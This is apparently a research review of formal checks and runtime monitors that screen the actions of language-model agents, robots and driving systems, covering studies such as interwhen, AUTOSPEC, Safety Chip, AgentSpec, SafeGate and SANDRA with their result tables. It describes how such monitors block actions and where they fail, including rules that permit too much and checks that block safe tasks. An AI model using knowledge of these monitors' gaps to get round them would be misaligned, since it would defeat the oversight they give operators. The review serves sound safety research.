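Language models became much better at formalization between 2024 and 2025. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, October 2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The models had to determine whether a written plan was valid.

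Each language model translated the plan into a description that the model checker NuSMV could read. Every fact became a yes-or-no variable, and every action became a change to those variables that could happen only if its preconditions held. The goal became an LTL formula requiring the goal to be true eventually. NuSMV then determined whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the researchers asked the language models to judge the plans directly.

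| Result (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without a verdict from NuSMV | 34.6 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy where NuSMV reached a verdict | 52.1 | 95.9 |
| Correct verdicts from NuSMV, as a share of all plans | 34.0 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy when the model judged the plan directly | 80.4 | 99.6 |

The third row combines the first two and counts every missing verdict as a failure. By this measure, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict more than two and a half times as often as GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o produced code that NuSMV could run, the verdict was right only about half the time, so valid syntax was a poor sign of a correct translation.

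Both models were more accurate without formal verification, and GPT-5 took about a third as long. Huang and colleagues likewise found that language models often plan better directly than through formal code. A formal check can still be worthwhile for an operator who needs a verdict that others can inspect and reproduce. But its guarantee applies only to the translated plan, and in this test the translation caused more errors than the check prevented.

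The accuracy scores may also overstate the quality of the translations, because a faulty translation can still lead to the right answer when there are only two possible answers. Ramani and colleagues found cases where a description written by GPT-5 passed the check but did not fully match the original plan. They had not yet measured how often this happened.

Training may reduce such errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) train a model to translate ordinary language into LTL, using verification results as rewards. Their system first translates the text into an intermediate form, which a fixed procedure then converts into LTL while preserving its structure. This prevents errors in the second step, but the first step still depends on a learned model. A logical check also cannot identify every misunderstanding. The weak 24-hour rule is valid and consistent, so a checker needs other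 information to determine that the rule should forbid late cancellations.

### Generating checks from a policy document

Some systems automate the whole process, from reading the policy to checking the agent. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write a short program for each rule in a policy and list when each program should run. For the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method, the program compares the two payment methods just before the agent cancels an order. If they differ, the system blocks the cancellation and sends the agent a description of the error. If the agent still fails after five corrections, the system returns no solution.

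The study reports that Qwen3-30B's average success on the telephone tasks of τ²-bench rose from 32% to 87%. Most of this gain did not come from the policy. The table separates the sources of the checks. In solo mode, the agent has all the customer's information and tools from the start, while in dual mode it has to work with a simulated customer.

| Checks in use | Solo mode, success (%) | Dual mode, success (%) |
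|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| From the policy | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| From the policy and earlier runs | 71.1 | Not reported |
| From the policy, earlier runs and the user's request | 87.7 | 55.3 |

In solo mode, the policy checks added about 10 of the 55 points. The researchers found the next set of checks by studying a small number of runs for rules that the policy did not fully state. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark's correct answer was exactly 2 GB. A check for exactly 2 GB raises the score, but it enforces the benchmark's answer rather than the written norm. For the last set, a small language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the agent should make. These checks help the agent finish the task, which is useful but separate from policy compliance.

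The policy checks did better in dual mode, which is closer to real customer service. They added nearly 17 of the 31 points there, so checks from a policy document can produce a substantial gain on their own.

The same checks also worked unchanged with other agents. In solo mode, the full set raised success from 47.1% to 84.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 71.5% to 94.7% with GPT-5.4 Mini. An operator can therefore write and review the checks once and use them with several models.

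These results come from Python checks that people had validated. Bhat and colleagues also tried to reduce this human work by using Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Claude first writes a formal specification of each rule, then a program to test it, and finally a proof that the program agrees with the specification in every case. If the proof fails, Claude can use the error to correct its work. Success in solo mode was 83.8% with these generated checks and 87.7% with the validated Python checks.

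The small difference suggests that a proof can replace much of the code review. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict. If Claude specified the 24-hour rule as "h ≤ 24 ⇒ A", it could prove that its program matched the specification, and the agent could still cancel at 30 hours because the formula does not restrict what happens after 24. The person has less to read but must still catch the kind of error that left the airline rules under-constrained.

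Vague policies are harder to translate into checks. AgentSafetyBench, a collection of tests for unsafe behaviour, describes one failure as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, but does not specify what information is necessary. The checks that Claude wrote from such descriptions raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%. They also blocked calls in doubtful cases, which stopped the agent from completing some tasks it could have done safely.

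*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar design from IBM. Before the agent starts work, the system turns a policy document into guard code for each tool, and the guards then check every call. The researchers tested it on the τ-bench airline tasks and call the results encouraging but preliminary.

In the PolicyGuard study, the generated checker ToolGuard helped a weak agent but harmed a strong one, so an operator should test generated rules with the agent that will use them.

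### Correcting rules from labelled runs

Expert rules can be wrong too, so a machine-written set that matches them is not necessarily good. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written AgentSpec rules and revises them automatically, using recorded runs that people labelled as safe or unsafe. It makes the revisions with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, rather than with a language model.

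The system first collects the runs that the current rules misjudge. It then searches for the simplest combination of conditions that holds in the missed unsafe runs but not in the safe runs that the rules wrongly flagged. It uses these conditions to generate possible edits, tests them on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score. For example, if a rule that blocks every destructive file operation raises false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, the system can add an exception for those files. If the new rule misses deletions that use a particular Python function, the system can add that function as another condition for blocking.

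The table compares the expert rules with the revised ones. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R).

| Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code, revised | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Household, expert | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household, revised | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The expert code rules were too strict, and the expert household rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. Both sets improved greatly after the system revised them, but the household result is probably too favourable because it covers all 52 unsafe household runs in the dataset, which seem to include runs the system used to revise the rules. In another test, Ma and colleagues held out 30% of the runs, and F1 on those was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks.

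A language model that was given ten labelled examples and classified the runs directly had an F1 of 0.813 for code and 0.881 for household tasks. The revised rules did better in both settings in the main test, but they also used more labelled runs.

This method could also help with machine-written rules, because a labelled violation would show that a rule such as the 24-hour one permits too much. It replaces some of the expert review with labelling, which people can do without knowing formal logic. But they still have to recognise the violation, and the solver can combine only conditions that someone has already programmed. The researchers supplied 16 to 24 conditions for each setting. If none of them describes a particular hazard, more labels will not help the system write a rule against it.

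## Whether the results hold for robots, vehicles and legal rules

Most of the evidence comes from customer service, where a checker can read the relevant facts from a database or a record of tool calls. The rules there are also mostly precise, such as a requirement that the agent run the flown-status check. A robot, by contrast, has to perceive the facts through sensors, and a car keeps moving while its checker rejects a decision. A privacy law depends on less precise words, such as "necessary". If the gains depend on precise rules and readable facts, they should shrink in these settings.

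### Robots with precise constraints

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early monitor for robots controlled by a language model. A person writes constraints in English, GPT-4 translates each one into LTL, and an expert checks the translation. A program then turns the formulas into an automaton whose states record which constraints the robot has met, has broken or still has to meet. Before each action, the monitor works out which state the action would lead to and blocks the action if it would break a constraint. GPT-4 then explains the problem, and the agent tries again.

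In one task, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. For example, it had to visit the bookshelf before the bedside table and turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. The monitor blocked the agent's first step, towards the bedside table, and later its attempt to pick up the book while the coffee machine was off. It also blocked the agent from finishing before it had put some mail on the office table, as another constraint required. These constraints are arbitrary and have little to do with safety, but a program can test them exactly.

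The researchers ran two such tasks on a real Spot robot, adding up to ten constraints. All runs were safe with the monitor, compared with 34% when the same constraints were only in the prompt, and 98% of runs succeeded in both conditions. The prompted agent was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints and in none with more than five. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, and today's models would presumably follow ten simple constraints far better, so the size of this gap is mainly of historical interest.

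The conditions were also favourable. The researchers assumed that the monitor always knew the true state of every object and that the robot had no mechanical failures. In the simulated tests, the prompt contained a worked example with the correct sequence of actions for the task, which helps explain the high success rates.

Those simulated tests covered 20 household tasks with one to five constraints each. They are more useful because the researchers also ran the monitor with GPT-4's translations before any expert had checked them.

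| Agent | Navigation: safe (%) | Navigation: successful (%) | Handling objects: safe (%) | Handling objects: successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the prompt only | 56 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Monitor, unchecked translations | 84 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| Monitor, expert-checked translations | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

The researchers evidently scored the unchecked version by the correct formulas, since its own formulas would have given it 100%. The unchecked rules still prevented most of the violations, but they lowered task success by 12 to 24 points. Expert review eliminated the remaining violations and restored nearly all of the lost task success.

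### Household hazards and risky code

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household instructions that would cause harm, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. They wrote 12 rules by hand for 250 such instructions in ten categories. Without the rules, the share of instructions the agent carried out ranged from 0% for spill hazards to 79% for breakages. With the rules, it carried out none.

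One rule covers 96 of the 250 cases. It blocks pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Twelve rules can therefore cover many of the cases in a benchmark with similar hazards, but a real home probably has more kinds of hazard.

The agent completed a slightly smaller share of safe instructions with the rules (54.26%) than without them (58.62%). No single number of tasks below 500 can produce both percentages, so they probably cover different numbers of tasks. For example, the agent could have completed 51 of 94 tasks with the rules and 51 of 87 without them, in which case the rules may not have stopped any safe tasks.

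Hand-written rules worked less well for agents that write code, where judging whether a program is dangerous is less precise than checking whether a laptop is on a list. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 750 risky requests, and the agent tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The headline figure of over 90% matches the data only after excluding two categories in which, according to the researchers, the agent's code did not contain the flaw. A person made the final decision on flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

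### Screening a robot's commands

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses "formal logic" to screen commands for robots. The logic is part of a prompt, which a language model reads to decide whether a command is safe. SafePlan is therefore an LLM judge, and its results are not evidence about formal checking. With an ordinary prompt, three models accepted 61% to 86% of 494 unsafe commands and all 127 safe commands. With SafePlan, they accepted 6% to 8% of the unsafe commands and 57% to 71% of the safe ones.

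SafePlan's simulation results look better than they are because the researchers count correctly blocked code as a success. In one group of six tasks, GPT-4o with SafePlan ran no code and scored 100%.

The same team added real programs in a successor called SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). A language model first lists the hazards of a command, and the system matches them to safety templates written by people. A fixed procedure then accepts the command, rejects it or asks for more information. If it accepts, the templates supply conditions for the plan. A Z3-based verifier checks these conditions before the robot moves, and a monitor checks them again during execution.

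The main test covered 230 commands but only the first part of this process, up to the decision to accept or reject.

| System | Safe commands accepted (%) | Unsafe commands accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8 | 0 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39 |

Obi and colleagues argue that earlier constraint-checking systems, such as SELP and RoboGuard, catch only the dangers that someone anticipated, which would explain why these two accepted so many unsafe commands. The comparison puts SELP at a disadvantage because its design assumes that commands are safe. The SafeGate team also wrote both the templates and the benchmark.

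SafeGate and GPT-4o alone both blocked every unsafe command, but SafeGate accepted more of the safe ones. When a command lacked important information, such as what was in a bottle, the right response was to ask. GPT-4o did so for 91% of these commands and SafeGate for only 28%. The researchers describe their tests on a real robot without giving figures, so the study doesn't show how much the Z3 check improves plans.

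### Rules from laboratory manuals

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 203 rules that people wrote for people to follow, drawing on laboratory manuals, chemical databases and experts. They then trained a language model to translate such rules into records for a monitor. For hydrochloric acid, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes a record that names both substances, the actions concerned (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to test and the response (block).

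The study's abstract reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. The first figure is for rules translated by Qwen3-8B before training, and the second is for the fully developed translator. The simulated robots had monitors in both cases, so the drop measures the benefit of better translation rather than the effect of adding a monitor. Even the better translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of rules from sources it had not seen in training, which probably explains many of the remaining unsafe events.

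The language model in LabGuard writes only the rules. In the robot tests, a separate control program, trained by imitation, produced the actions, so the study provides more evidence about formalization than about language-model plans.

### Traffic rules

Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on eight simulated driving scenarios in which a car run by the driving software Apollo had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or failed to finish its journey. They used six rules from FixDrive, an earlier system for repairing driving behaviour. One rule makes the car keep larger distances when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. With the rules, every run complied. But Apollo is conventional driving software, not a language model. The scenarios were also chosen because the car had failed in them, so they cannot show how often the rules would help in ordinary traffic.

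Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, check decisions that a language model does make. At each step, GPT-4o receives a description of the traffic and ranks three combinations of speed and lane choice, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The system turns the first choice into a temporal-logic formula and adds formulas for three German traffic rules:

- The car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
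- It does not brake abruptly without a reason.
- It obeys the speed limit.

The system then uses reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every position and speed the car could reach while avoiding other vehicles and satisfying the formulas. If the region becomes empty, the car cannot carry out the choice lawfully, and the system tests the next choice. If all three choices fail, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre, usually hard braking.

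The researchers compared versions with and without the traffic rules in the formal check. Both versions checked for collisions and had the traffic rules in GPT-4o's prompt, so the comparison is unusually good at isolating the effect of checking those rules formally. The table averages results over three levels of simulated highway traffic, with 30 runs at each, and uses the variant that accounts for every movement other vehicles might make.

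| Result | Traffic rules only in the prompt | Traffic rules also in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that broke the safe-distance rule | 27% | 7% |
| Steps that broke the braking rule | 51% | 19% |
| Steps that broke the speed limit | 0% | 0% |
| Steps with an emergency manoeuvre | 6% | 26% |
| Average distance travelled | 96 m | 76 m |
| Runs with a collision | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The check clearly reduced violations, but the car also travelled about a fifth less distance. Some violations remained, partly because most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead. An airline agent can always comply by not cancelling a booking, but a car that is too close keeps breaking the rule until it has had time to fall back.

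Rules can also conflict. In an example at a city junction, the car was moving too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it could not satisfy both rules. Lin and colleagues resolve this by defining every emergency manoeuvre as justified braking. This is reasonable, but the system's own emergency braking, which the rules made four times as common, therefore never counts as a violation. The braking figure in the table may overstate the improvement as a result.

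The collision check seems to have helped as well. DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check, crashed in 23 of 90 runs in the same simulator. But DiLu is a different system, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

Verification took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to decide, far too long for real traffic. Testing all 12 possible combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o. A small local model reduced the decision time to 0.7 seconds.

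### Data-protection law

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, test compliance with Article 16 of Japan's law on personal information. A company may use personal data only as far as its stated purpose requires, unless the person consents or an exception applies. The exceptions include protecting someone's life when consent is difficult to obtain. The structure is easy to write in logic:

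compliant ⇔ within the purpose ∨ consent obtained ∨ an exception applies

A solver could evaluate this formula instantly, but someone first has to decide whether each part is true. Suppose a shop collected addresses "to improve our service" and now wants to send advertisements. The solver cannot determine from the formula whether advertising falls within that purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues use three GPT-3.5 agents to assess the legal text, the business context and the risks, and a fourth to make the decision. The system has no solver, so it is another LLM judge, and the study provides no evidence about formal checking. The study does show which cases are hard, and the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 200 written cases, 50 of each type.

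| Type of case | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly compliant | 16 | 90 |
| Clear violation | 100 | 100 |
| Compliant because of consent | 48 | 58 |
| Ambiguous | 40 | 40 |
| All | 51 | 72 |

Most of the gain came from clearly compliant cases, which the single agent usually rejected. Using the extra agents took nearly seven times as long and made no difference to the ambiguous cases. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but ambiguous cases would also be a problem for a formal checker, which needs a yes or no for every part of the formula.

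### Vague terms, exceptions and duties

Traffic law shows what it takes to make a vague norm precise. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of automated driving, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe how researchers consulted court decisions and legal experts to formalize the German requirement of a "sufficient" distance. One common rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading, in metres. SANDRA uses a formula based on braking instead:

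safe distance = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vt

Here v and u are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the reaction time. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds. The formula gives 75 − 45 + 12 = 42 metres, while the rule of thumb gives 54. A car that keeps a distance of 48 metres complies with the formula but breaks the rule of thumb, so the violation rate for a vague norm depends partly on how someone chose to define the norm.

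Researchers have also formalized exceptions. One framework in the survey forbids crossing a solid line but lets a car do so cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. "Rulebooks" rank the rules, so a car may break a minor one to avoid a collision. But Manas and colleagues find that most projects cover only part of the traffic code, such as highway driving, and that nobody has worked out how to formalize the whole code and keep it up to date.

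Duties have received less attention than prohibitions. SafePlan has a label for obligatory actions but treats them as merely permitted, so a robot that failed to do something required would not break a rule. The Safety Chip constraints do include simple duties, such as visiting the television after putting a book on the shelf. Legal duties are often more complicated. Breaking one rule can create a new obligation. For example, a company that leaks personal data may have to inform the people affected.

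None of these studies tests a formal checker on a language model's plans under a statute and its exceptions, or compares such a checker's verdicts with lawyers'. None tests duties that arise from an earlier breach. SafePlan and SafeGate include ethical concerns such as dignity, but rely on a language model to recognise them.

### Rule type and task length

The table compares the studies. Arrows run from the result without the check to the result with it, except for LabGuard.

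| System | Setting | Tasks | Rules and who wrote them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip, Yang and colleagues | Simulated homes | 20 | Up to 5 per task; GPT-4, checked by experts | Safe runs 56% → 100% |
| Safety Chip, Yang and colleagues | Real robot | 2 | Up to 10 per task; GPT-4, checked by experts | Safe runs 34% → 100% |
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Simulated household | 250 hazards | 12; the researchers | Hazards carried out, by category: 0–79% → 0% |
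| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Simulated driving, no language model | 8 scenarios | 6; adopted from FixDrive | All runs complied |
| SANDRA, Lin and colleagues | Simulated highway | 90 runs per version | 3; formalized by researchers from German law | Safe-distance violations 27% → 7% of steps |
| SafeGate, Obi and colleagues | Written commands | 230 | Templates; the researchers | Unsafe commands accepted: 0% with GPT-4o alone, 0% with SafeGate |
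| LabGuard, Yang and colleagues | Simulated laboratory, no language-model planner | Four levels of tasks | 203 source rules; translated by a language model | Unsafe events 39.5% → 23.8% with better translation |
| SafePlan, Obi and colleagues | Written commands | 621 | Criteria in a prompt; the researchers | No formal check |
| Legal verifier, Nguyen and colleagues | Written cases | 200 | One article of Japanese law | No formal check |

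The type of rule seems to matter more than the field. Robots reached full compliance when each rule concerned something a program could look up, such as whether a machine was on or an object was on a list. He and colleagues report 100% conformance for airline tasks, where the rules were also of this kind. Compliance improved but stayed incomplete when a rule concerned distances between moving vehicles. For rules taken from manuals, the result depended on the translation, and there is no result yet for statutes. Only one row with a measured effect comes from a real machine, and it covers two tasks.

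A checker becomes more useful as the list of rules grows, at least with older models: the prompted robot's result fell from 75% to 0% as the list grew. These studies hardly test longer tasks. The laptop hazard takes five actions, each SANDRA run lasts six seconds, and the check in the table looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, with the emergency manoeuvre as a fallback.

Dantas and colleagues note that monitors guarantee compliance only for the next step or a short period. A robot could therefore obey every rule at each step of a long task and still fail a duty at the end, for example if its battery ran out before it could close the fridge. Model checkers can cover a whole task, but the number of possible states grows too fast. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million combinations.
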